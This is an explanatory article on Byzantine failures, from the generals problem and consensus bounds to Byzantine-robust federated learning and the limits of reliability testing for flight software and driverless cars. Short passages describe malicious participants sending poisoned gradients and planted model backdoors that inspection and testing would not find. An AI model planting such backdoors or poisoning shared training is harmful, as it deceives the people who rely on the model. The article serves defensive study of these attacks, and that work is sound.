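# Byzantine and unverifiable failures in machine learning for safety-critical use

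## What a Byzantine failure is, and when a failure cannot be verified

A Byzantine failure is a fault in which one part of a system keeps participating but may do anything, including sending wrong values that look right, and the other parts do not know which one is faulty. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which described computers as generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The same problem now arises in machine learning, where hospitals, phones or rented computers train a model together, and where a finished model can have a fault that its users cannot see.

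A *participant* is anything that contributes to a joint result, such as a computer, a data holder, a sensor or an AI agent. An honest participant follows the agreed procedure, even if its data are unusual. A Byzantine participant may behave arbitrarily, by accident or by intent. There are *n* participants in total, of which at most *f* may be Byzantine. A designer has to assume a value for *f* because nobody can count the Byzantine participants directly.

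### Crashes and Byzantine failures

A crash is much easier to handle than a Byzantine failure. A crashed computer stops responding, and in a system with deadlines the other computers can detect this. Without a deadline, they can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, a tutorial on keeping a service available by running several copies of it, calls a detectable crash a *fail-stop* failure, in which the component enters a state that lets the others detect the failure and then stops. A component with a Byzantine failure may instead act maliciously and collude with other faulty components.

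Tolerating Byzantine failures takes more copies of a service than tolerating crashes. If up to *f* copies may crash, Schneider requires *f* + 1, because at least one copy survives and every answer that arrives is correct. If up to *f* copies may be Byzantine, he requires 2*f* + 1, because some answers may be false and the correct ones have to outvote them. A service therefore needs three machines to survive two crashes and five to survive two Byzantine failures.

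Byzantine failures can happen without an attacker. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, so that some processors read a 0 and others a 1. Even a working clock can give two processors different times if they read it just as it advances. For machine learning, *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists software bugs, hardware bugs and corrupted data as causes alongside malicious players.

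### What makes a setting safety-critical

A setting is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill people, often before anyone has time to correct it. Aircraft flight control is the standard example. The computers act on sensor readings continuously, and no pilot can check each value before the control surfaces move. Any protection against false values has to work at that speed too. SAFEbus, a data network on the Boeing 777, adds a delay on the order of a microsecond to tolerate Byzantine faults.

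*Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes a slower failure. Abbott Diabetes Care recalled certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, because they gave readings below the true level. A wearer who trusts a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate or skip a dose of insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. Because the faulty sensors kept producing believable numbers, wearers had less reason to measure their blood sugar another way than if the sensors had stopped working.

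Schneider advises designers of life-critical systems to assume that failures may be Byzantine, which is the weakest assumption they can make about what a faulty part will do. A design that relies on failures taking a particular form can fail when they take another. For most other applications, Schneider considers the fail-stop assumption good enough.

### One round of distributed learning

A machine-learning model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on some data. The *gradient* is the vector that tells the trainer how to change each parameter to reduce that loss. (Strictly, it points towards greater loss, so the trainer subtracts it.) In distributed learning, many participants compute gradients for one shared model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant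 Machine Learning*, set out a round as follows, with a central server that they assume to be reliable:

1. The server sends the current parameters, $x_t$, to all *n* participants.
2. Each honest participant estimates the gradient from a sample of data and returns it. A Byzantine participant may return any vector whatever.
3. The server puts the *n* vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ through an *aggregation rule* $F$, a function that combines them into one vector.
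4. The server updates the parameters and starts the next round:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size, which sets how far the parameters move in one round. $F$ is usually the average. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes the standard defence, which replaces only the average, using a rule that limits the damage from false vectors.

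A missing vector is easy to handle. Blanchard and colleagues have the server replace it with a vector of zeros. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, expel the participant that failed to send it, reasoning that only a faulty participant would miss a fixed deadline. No such test exists for a false vector that arrives on time.

In federated learning, each participant keeps its own data and shares only its updates. *FedGuard* (2025) cites Google's Gboard keyboard, which predicts the next word a user will type, and Apple's Siri as real uses. In these systems, a participant usually trains the model on its private data for a while before returning the resulting change, but the round otherwise follows the same steps.

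Allouah and colleagues define the server's goal as minimising the average loss of the honest participants alone, because a Byzantine participant's "loss" can be anything, which makes an average over everyone meaningless. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) still uses that goal. However, the server does not know which participants are honest. It also cannot see the participants' data or whether they did the computation properly, as *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains. Checking the computation by having every participant repeat the others' work would defeat the purpose of dividing it.

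### Two worlds that send the same messages

Most proofs that some degree of protection is impossible rest on one argument, which needs only two sensors.

Suppose two thermometers in the same tank read 10 and 20 degrees, and either may be faulty. The tank is at 10 degrees if the first is correct and at 20 if the second is. A computer that receives only these readings cannot distinguish the two cases, so it gives the same answer in both. An answer of 10 could be wrong by 10 degrees, while an answer of 15 would be wrong by 5 in either case, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. This error has no fixed limit, because it is half the gap between the readings, and a faulty thermometer can give any reading. If the second thermometer were faulty and read 1,010 degrees, the best compromise would be wrong by 500.

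Liu and colleagues turn this into a proof about learning. Each of two participants has a cost function, which scores every possible setting of a parameter and is lowest at the setting that best suits that participant's data. Suppose a method is guaranteed to return an answer within a distance ε of the honest participant's best setting. The Byzantine participant copies the honest one's cost function and shifts it by slightly more than 2ε. The copy has the same shape as the original, so nothing about it looks suspicious. The answer must then be within ε of one best setting in the first world and within ε of the other in the second, and no number satisfies both. With best settings at 10 and 20 and ε = 4, the answer would have to lie between 6 and 14 and also between 16 and 24. The same construction works for any ε.

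The proof covers deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input. Randomising the method does not restore the guarantee. A randomised method gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds, and the two acceptable ranges do not overlap, so in at least one world its answer is acceptable at most half the time.

### Why one half is the limit

The two-sensor problem also arises with ten thermometers if up to five may be Byzantine. If five read 10 and five read 20, either group could be the honest one. An eleventh thermometer removes the ambiguity, provided that honest thermometers agree. If six read 10 and five read 20, the tank cannot be at 20, because six thermometers would then be faulty, one more than the assumption allows.

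So when *f* is at least *n*/2, no method that relies only on the participants' messages can guarantee any bound on its error. The fraction at which guarantees disappear is called the *breakdown point*, and its classical value is one half. Below it, simple methods can work on single numbers. Blanchard and colleagues point to the median, which cannot fall outside the range of the honest values as long as *n* is greater than 2*f*. For example, three honest readings of 9.8, 10 and 10.1 and two false readings of 1,000 have a median of 10.1 but an average of about 406. Extending that protection to vectors with billions of entries takes much more work.

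The limit of one half assumes a trusted server that receives everyone's messages, so many systems cannot reach it. If participants must instead agree among themselves using unsigned messages, a faulty one can send conflicting messages to different participants, and the Byzantine share must stay below one third.

There are two ways around the limit: accept a weaker guarantee, or add verified data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes both, starting from the same symmetry. If half the data are fake, the fakes can follow the real distribution exactly except for a shift in its mean. The first method returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that one of them is accurate. For the thermometers, the list would be "10 or 20". The second uses a small amount of verified data to choose from the list. Choosing among *m* answers takes a number of verified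 data points roughly proportional to the logarithm of *m*, so the number needed grows slowly as the list gets longer.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, apply the second idea to federated learning. Their server holds a trustworthy dataset, so their method needs only one honest participant, however many malicious ones there are. In tests on three standard image datasets, it did better than the average, the median and several other aggregation rules. The method depends on the trusted data being representative of what the honest participants know. This is fairly easy to meet when participants have similar data, but if they are hospitals with very different patients, it is harder to say whose data should serve as the reference.

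### Three kinds of failure that escape verification

A failure is unverifiable when no check available to the other components can distinguish it from correct behaviour. This can happen for three different reasons.

**Honest outliers.** Honest participants can send gradients that point in different directions because their data differ. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the examples of hospitals, whose scans reflect the patients of their region, and phones, whose data reflect their owners' habits. To the server, an unusual hospital and a careful attacker can look alike. A rule that favours the vector nearest its neighbours may swing between honest subgroups, or accept a false vector placed in the middle of them. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that defences which work well when participants' data are similar become much weaker as the data diverge, because the differences make an attacker harder to detect.

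For example, suppose that three sensors each measure the temperature in a different part of a building, at most one is Byzantine, and the server must estimate the average of the honest readings. The readings are 10, 15 and 20 degrees. If the 20 is false, the honest average is 12.5; if the 10 is false, it is 17.5. The server therefore cannot guarantee an error below 2.5 degrees, even though at least two of the sensors are honest. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes more generally that the unavoidable error grows with the differences between honest users. Discarding all unusual data does not solve the problem, because the model then learns nothing from the unusual hospital's patients.

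Some faults are too rare to show up reliably in tests. Suppose a flight computer has a fault that occurs, on average, once in a million hours of operation. It will pass a 10,000-hour test about 99 times in 100. A computer without the fault will pass every time, so a pass is very weak evidence that the fault is absent. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with the fault, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would encounter it about three times a year. The test can miss the fault without anyone lying, because the evidence that would reveal it takes longer to collect than the test lasts.

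**Defects hidden from inspection.** Sometimes the inspector lacks access. In federated learning, for example, the server receives an update but not the data or computation behind it. Even full access may not be enough to find a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs with a secret feature. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the model's maker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the parameters will find. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find it, because a tester who does not know the secret feature would include it only by luck.

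## From 1978: how many faulty computers an agreement can survive

The Byzantine generals problem came out of an attempt to build a computer that could fly an airliner. In 1973, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer for the safety-critical functions of an aircraft. NASA was studying designs that would save fuel by giving up much of an aircraft's natural stability, so a safe flight would depend on computers constantly adjusting the controls. The target was a failure probability below one in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight.

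*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) described the Software Implemented Fault Tolerance design. Several ordinary computers, typically three, ran each critical task and stored the results in their own memories, which the others could read but not change. A computer that needed a result read all the copies and used the majority value. A broken computer therefore could not overwrite the others' data or outvote them. When the copies disagreed, a supervising program identified the faulty computer and moved its tasks elsewhere.

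The voting worked only if the computers were on the same step, so their clocks had to stay within about 50 microseconds of each other. Engineers usually synchronised three clocks by having each one read the other two and set itself to the median. Wensley and colleagues showed how a single faulty clock defeats this method. Suppose clock A reads 12 microseconds past some agreed moment, and clock B, which runs slightly slower, reads 10. Clock C is faulty and gives a reading of 13 to A but 9 to B. A then has the readings 10, 12 and 13, while B has 9, 10 and 12. Each clock's own time is the median, so neither is adjusted. If C keeps giving inconsistent readings like these, A and B drift apart until the system fails.

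Both medians are within the range of the honest clocks, as they should be, but they differ because no central server computes one median for everybody. A weak electrical pulse could cause this disagreement. Wensley and colleagues guarded against such behaviour even where it looked unrealistically malicious, because they could not calculate how likely it was.

### Why three participants cannot tolerate one liar

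Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, generalized the clock problem. Each participant has a private value, such as a sensor reading, and sends messages to the others one at a time. Every honest participant must end with the same list of values, one for each participant. The list must show the real value for each honest participant, but can show anything for a Byzantine one. Pease and colleagues admit that the SIFT team had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would achieve this.

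Lamport and colleagues restated the problem in terms of generals. Their version deals with one entry of the list at a time. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who then tell one another what order they received. All honest lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is honest, it must be the order the commander sent.

With one commander and two lieutenants, there are three cases to compare:

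1. The commander is honest and orders an attack. Lieutenant 2 is Byzantine and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack.
2. The commander is honest and orders a retreat. Lieutenant 1 is Byzantine and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. Lieutenant 2 has to retreat.
3. The commander is Byzantine, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants are honest and pass on what they heard.

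In case 3, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as in case 1, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 receives the same messages as in case 2, so he retreats. The two honest lieutenants obey different orders, so no method works in all three cases.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust this informal argument because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. One gap is that the lieutenants might expose the liar by exchanging more messages. Pease and colleagues closed this gap with a rigorous proof. In case 3, the commander always sends Lieutenant 1 what the honest commander in case 1 would send, and Lieutenant 2 what the honest commander in case 2 would send. In cases 1 and 2, the Byzantine lieutenant sends the other lieutenant what an honest lieutenant would send in case 3. The messages then match however many rounds there are.

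The result for larger groups follows from the result for three. Suppose someone had a method by which six participants could tolerate two Byzantine ones. Three computers could then each play the part of two of the six. If one computer were Byzantine, it would corrupt only two of the six, which the method can tolerate, so the three computers would reach agreement despite a liar. Since that is impossible, the method for six cannot exist. The same argument works whenever *n* is at most 3*f*, because the participants then fit into three groups of no more than *f*. Agreement with unsigned messages therefore needs

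$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

Lamport recalls, in a note on the 1980 paper, that people had generally assumed, mistakenly, that three processors could tolerate one fault. A former Boeing engineer told him in 1997 that the company's passenger-aircraft designers knew of the problem and allowed for it, but that those working on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s had not understood it.

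### Four participants and one traitor

Four participants are enough for one traitor, provided that every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone can tell when a message is missing. Lamport and colleagues call messages of this kind *oral*, because a participant can misreport what it has heard. Their algorithm for one commander and three lieutenants has three steps:

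1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant forwards the order it received to the other two.
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the three orders it now holds, and retreats if there is no majority. A missing order counts as "retreat".

First, suppose that the commander is honest and Lieutenant 3 is Byzantine. The commander sends "attack" to all three lieutenants. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each forward "attack" to the other two lieutenants. Lieutenant 3 lies and sends "retreat" to Lieutenants 1 and 2.

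Now suppose the commander is Byzantine and all three lieutenants are honest. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. Each lieutenant forwards exactly what it received.

| Byzantine participant | Honest lieutenant | Order from the commander | Orders from the other lieutenants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
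| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 2) | attack |

Lieutenants 1 and 2 receive the same messages in both cases, so they can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 lied. They don't need to know, because attacking is correct either way. With only two lieutenants, each would have received two conflicting messages and had no majority to follow.

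To tolerate more traitors, the participants repeat the forwarding step. Each lieutenant acts as the commander of a smaller exchange to pass on the order it received, and this continues for *f* + 1 rounds. The proof works down from *f* to zero. If the commander is honest, honest lieutenants are a majority, so their reports outnumber the false ones. If the commander is a traitor, at most *f* − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors, so the smaller exchanges have enough honest members to succeed, and every honest lieutenant has the same reports to count.

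The number of messages grows quickly. Sending one order takes 9 messages with four participants and one traitor, 156 with seven and two, and 3,609 with ten and three. Later algorithms need far fewer messages but no fewer rounds in the worst case, because Fischer and Lynch proved that any solution for *f* traitors needs at least *f* + 1 rounds.

### What signatures change

A traitor in the three-participant proof succeeds by misreporting what someone else sent. If each participant can attach a signature that nobody else can forge and everyone can check, a Byzantine lieutenant can withhold an honest commander's order but cannot change it. If a Byzantine commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the signed orders, see that the commander lied, and follow the same fixed rule for conflicting orders, such as retreating.

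With signatures and *f* + 1 rounds of forwarding, honest participants can agree no matter how many of the others are Byzantine. This works because an order that first reaches someone in the last round carries *f* + 1 signatures, so at least one is from an honest participant who has already sent the order to everyone. However, a service is still not reliable if most of its computers are Byzantine. The honest computers would agree on their inputs, but outvoting the false outputs takes 2*f* + 1 computers in total, the figure Lamport gives for systems with signatures.

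Signatures can require little computation if the threat is a random fault instead of an attacker. Lamport and colleagues suggest treating the message as a number, multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a power of two. With 32-bit numbers, a malfunctioning processor would produce the right signature by chance about once in four billion tries. Lamport complains that most designers missed this. They ruled out signatures as too computationally demanding and used 3*f* + 1 processors where 2*f* + 1 would have been enough.

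### What the network has to provide

So far, every participant has been able to contact every other directly. If messages have to pass through intermediaries, a Byzantine intermediary can alter them. To guard against this, the sender can send copies along routes that have no intermediary in common. At most *f* of these routes contain a Byzantine participant, so with 2*f* + 1 routes, most copies arrive intact. With only 2*f* routes, half the copies may be false, and the receiver cannot tell which half. Lamport credits Danny Dolev with working out these connectivity requirements, and *The Byzantine Generals*, by Dolev, Lamport and colleagues, combined them with the earlier results.

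A network of *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 participants can therefore still be too sparse. A ring of four computers has enough members to tolerate one traitor, but each computer can reach the one opposite by only two routes, and the traitor may be on one of them. Signatures relax the connectivity requirement too. If a forwarded message is altered, it fails its check, so the honest participants only need to be able to reach one another through honest intermediaries.

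### When messages have no deadline

The algorithms above also must detect missing messages, which requires a known limit on message delays and roughly synchronised clocks. A system with such limits is *synchronous*. In an *asynchronous* system, a message may take any length of time to arrive, so a computer that sends nothing may have failed or may just be slow.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol for an asynchronous system can guarantee a decision on even a single bit if one participant may crash. This holds even if no participant sends false messages and every message sent to a working participant eventually arrives intact.

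The proof concerns *undecided* states, from which the system could still end up deciding either 0 or 1. Some starting state must be undecided. If none were, the participants' starting bits would fix the outcome in advance, with some combinations leading to 0 and others to 1. Changing one participant's bit at a time can turn a combination that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, so at some step changing a single participant's bit flips the outcome. But if that participant crashes at the start, the others never learn its bit and must decide the same way in both cases.

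The second step shows that the system can stay undecided. Suppose that every way of delivering a certain message M would settle the outcome. Then there must be another message, M′, such that delivering M first settles the outcome on 0, while delivering M′ and then M settles it on 1. If the two messages go to different participants, their order doesn't affect the final state, so it can't change the outcome. If they go to the same participant, that participant may fall silent, and the others must then decide without knowing which order occurred. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the system can always deliver M eventually and remain undecided, and an unlucky pattern of delays can postpone the decision forever.

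A protocol has *safety* if it never decides anything wrong and *liveness* if it eventually decides something. The theorem shows that an asynchronous system cannot guarantee both, though a protocol can still prevent participants from deciding on different values. Fischer and colleagues point out that practical systems can avoid this limit by making timing assumptions or accepting a weaker guarantee, such as a decision with probability 1, which randomised protocols can provide.

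In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) proposed a more realistic timing assumption. In one version of *partial synchrony*, message delays and relative processor speeds have fixed limits that nobody knows in advance. A protocol can then keep lengthening its deadlines until they are long enough.

When delays are uncertain, agreement again requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants, even with signatures. Since *f* participants may never reply, no participant can safely wait for more than *n* − *f* answers. The missing answers may all be from slow but honest participants, while *f* of those received are false. This leaves *n* − 2*f* honest answers, which must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

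Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol for these conditions that was fast enough for everyday use. Earlier algorithms either assumed a synchronous system or ran too slowly. Their protocol runs a service on 3*f* + 1 computers, of which at most *f* may be faulty. One computer proposes the order in which to process requests. The others compare the proposals they receive, and a computer carries out a request only when 2*f* + 1 computers support the same place for it in the order. Any two groups of that size share at least *f* + 1 members, so at least one non-faulty computer belongs to both, and it would not support two different requests for the same place. With four computers, one of them faulty, any two groups of three share at least two members. This reasoning does not depend on deadlines, so delays cannot break safety. If the proposing computer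 stalls, the others replace it after a time-out, and liveness depends on those time-outs eventually being long enough.

The protocol saved the most time by authenticating messages with secret keys shared between computers, which takes much less computation than public-key signatures. Castro and Liskov tested the protocol on a version of NFS, a standard system for sharing files over a network, and found it 3% slower than the ordinary version on a single machine. In a later journal version of their paper, they compared it with several commercial-grade NFS systems, and the results ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower.

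### Agreeing on a number

Sensor readings and clock corrections rarely have to be identical, so participants may settle for close values. This does not reduce the number of participants needed. Lamport and colleagues imagine lieutenants who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. A commander could then send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat", and lieutenants who agreed on the time to within ten minutes could work out a common order from it. If three participants could reach approximate agreement, they could therefore also solve the original problem, which is impossible for three.

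Approximate agreement does avoid the result of Fischer and colleagues. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) gives a simple method that works even in asynchronous systems. In each round, every participant sends its number to all the others, discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers it receives, and averages a selection of the rest.

In an example with four participants, three are honest and hold 10, 14 and 20. The fourth is Byzantine and sends 1,000 to the first, −1,000 to the second and 14 to the third. The first participant discards 10 and 1,000 and averages 14 and 20 to get 17. The second discards −1,000 and 20 and gets 12, and the third gets 14. The gap between the highest and lowest honest numbers has fallen from 10 to 5. In a synchronous system this gap at least halves in every round, so after seven rounds it is below 0.1.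 The honest numbers also stay within their original range, because any false number outside it is discarded.

The synchronous method needs 3*f* + 1 participants. The asynchronous method of Dolev and colleagues needs more than 5*f*, but Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced this to 3*f* + 1.

### Agreeing on a vector

Agreeing on a vector, such as a gradient, one number at a time can fail. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with four participants, one of them Byzantine. The three honest participants hold the probabilities (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If the participants agree on each number separately, they may arrive at (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each number is within the range of the honest participants' values for its position, but the three add up to 1/2 rather than 1, so they are not a valid set of probabilities.

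Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the *convex hull* of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two points is the line between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. If *d* is the number of entries in each vector, exact agreement in a synchronous system is possible if and only if

$$n \ge \max(3f + 1,\ (d + 1)f + 1)$$

Four participants, one of them possibly Byzantine, are too few to guarantee a safe answer when each holds a vector of three numbers, although four are enough for a single number. For example, their vectors could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which are the corners of a tetrahedron. Any one of the four could be false, so a safe answer must lie in the hull of every set of three, and each of those hulls is a face of the tetrahedron. The three faces that meet at (0, 0, 0) share only that corner,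 which is not on the fourth face, so no safe answer exists.

To prove sufficiency, Vaidya and Garg use a theorem of Tverberg, which says that any (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 points can be divided into *f* + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point. Removing any *f* points leaves at least one group whole, so the shared point lies in the convex hull of the honest participants' points, whichever *f* participants are Byzantine. For approximate agreement in an asynchronous system, the requirement rises to (*d* + 2)*f* + 1. Mendes and Herlihy published the same limit in 2013.

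These formulas require far too many participants for modern machine learning. For a model with a billion parameters, tolerating a single Byzantine participant would take 1,000,000,002 participants, and tolerating ten would take more than ten billion. If ten of 100 participants may be Byzantine, the group can agree on vectors of at most eight numbers. With a hundred vectors of a billion entries each, the region of safe answers is empty for almost any set of gradients, because the vectors form the corners of a many-dimensional version of the tetrahedron. Even where a safe answer exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Vaidya and Garg's method goes through every possible set of *n* − *f* participants, and with 100 participants and ten Byzantine there are about 17 trillion such sets.

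*Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) reduces the requirement to *n* > 3*f*, whatever the dimension, when participants can test whether an input is valid. There is usually no such test for a gradient computed from private data.

Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, relax the goal instead. They replace the convex hull with the smallest ball that contains the honest vectors, and allow the result to lie somewhat outside it. Each participant draws the smallest ball around every sufficiently large set of the vectors it has received and looks for a point common to all the balls. In high dimensions there may be no such point, but when *n* > 3*f*, any three of the balls share a point, and they prove that enlarging every radius by about 22% then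 gives all the balls a common point. The resulting method for synchronous systems works in any dimension when *n* > 3*f*, and the ball around the honest vectors shrinks by at least 13% per round.

The guarantee is loose for a gradient, because the result may lie up to √6 (about 2.45) radii from the centre of the original ball. If the honest gradients fill a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from zero, the agreed gradient could point in the opposite direction to all of them. The protection is strong only when the honest gradients are close together compared with their length.

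Even the convex hull is a poor target if the aim is to average the honest participants' gradients. If nine honest participants hold 0 and a tenth holds 100, their average is 10, but 100 is in the hull and so is an allowed answer. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) addresses the distance from the honest average directly, as does later work on averaging agreement for distributed learning.

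### Agreeing on a wrong value

None of these protocols checks an agreed value against the outside world. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution only ensures that all processors use the same value. If an altimeter reports 3,000 metres to every flight computer when the aircraft is at 300, the computers will agree on 3,000 without detecting a problem. Exchanging messages can only test whether the computers received the same reading, so it cannot expose this Byzantine fault. Using several altimeters would help, as long as most of them were right.

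The computers can also introduce the error themselves. If all four machines in Castro and Liskov's system run the same program, one bug can make all four return the same wrong answer, although the design tolerates only one faulty machine. Copies of a single language model could likewise all make the same mistake. The usual remedy is to have different teams write separate versions of the program. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper, calls this difficult and not always effective, because many developers make similar mistakes.

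## From 1986: why testing and voting cannot show that failures are rare enough

Agreement among computers does not protect against a bug they all share, so a designer also needs evidence that the software rarely fails. For the most critical systems on an airliner, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of causing such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

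A manufacturer would need far too long to show by testing that a system meets the target. Having several separately written programs vote on every output helps much less than you would expect from simple arithmetic.

### How long a test has to run

Software does not wear out. A program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, and it will do the same next year. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so to an observer the failures look random. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), assume that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure. If the system fails on average λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then very close to

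$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose a system passes a test of *t* hours. To rule out a failure rate of λ with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the required test time is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would need more than 340 years. These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. One failure raises the required time to about 4.7/λ, and two raise it to about 6.3/λ.

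Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. They calculate that, for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours with probability $t_0/(t_0 + t)$. After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of completing a ten-hour flight is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, and no airline could accept a 1% risk of failure on every flight. An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a more favourable conclusion, but that confidence comes mostly from those beliefs rather than from the test.

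Fixing bugs during the test does not help enough. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long test would show that it had not.

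Faster testing works for systems that receive inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli consider a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and a test rig that can try ten inputs per second. If the system receives only one input a day in use, the expected wait for a failure at the target rate is 1.3 years. For a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs per second, it is over a million years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate, that cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

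### What driverless mileage can support

Driverless cars have an easier target, because people compare them with human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the human rate is one death in about three million hours, some 300 times the rate aircraft designers aim for.

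Suppose that a fleet of driverless taxis has covered 250 million miles and had 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to measure well over this distance. If human drivers have three per million miles, they would have had about 750, and the taxis about 150. Chance alone would be unlikely to move the estimated reduction outside roughly 77% to 83%. The choice of human drivers is a larger source of doubt, because they must have faced similar roads, traffic and weather for the comparison to be fair.

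The same 250 million miles are not enough to support a claim about deaths. The average human rate would produce about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall short of the requirement. One death in any crash counted against the fleet would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars had cut deaths by 80%, in line with the injury figure, would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. The human average also includes rural roads and motorways. If human drivers on the streets where the taxis operate have half the average death rate, the required distances double.

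Past mileage is evidence about future safety only if the software and the driving conditions stay much the same. Every car in the fleet also runs the same software, so the cars can fail in the same situations. If the software misreads a certain layout of roadworks, for example, every car that reaches such a layout may drive into the roadworks. An average over hundreds of millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the fleet will handle such situations.

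### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

If no test can show that one program is reliable enough, several less reliable programs might do better together. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more programs will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion.

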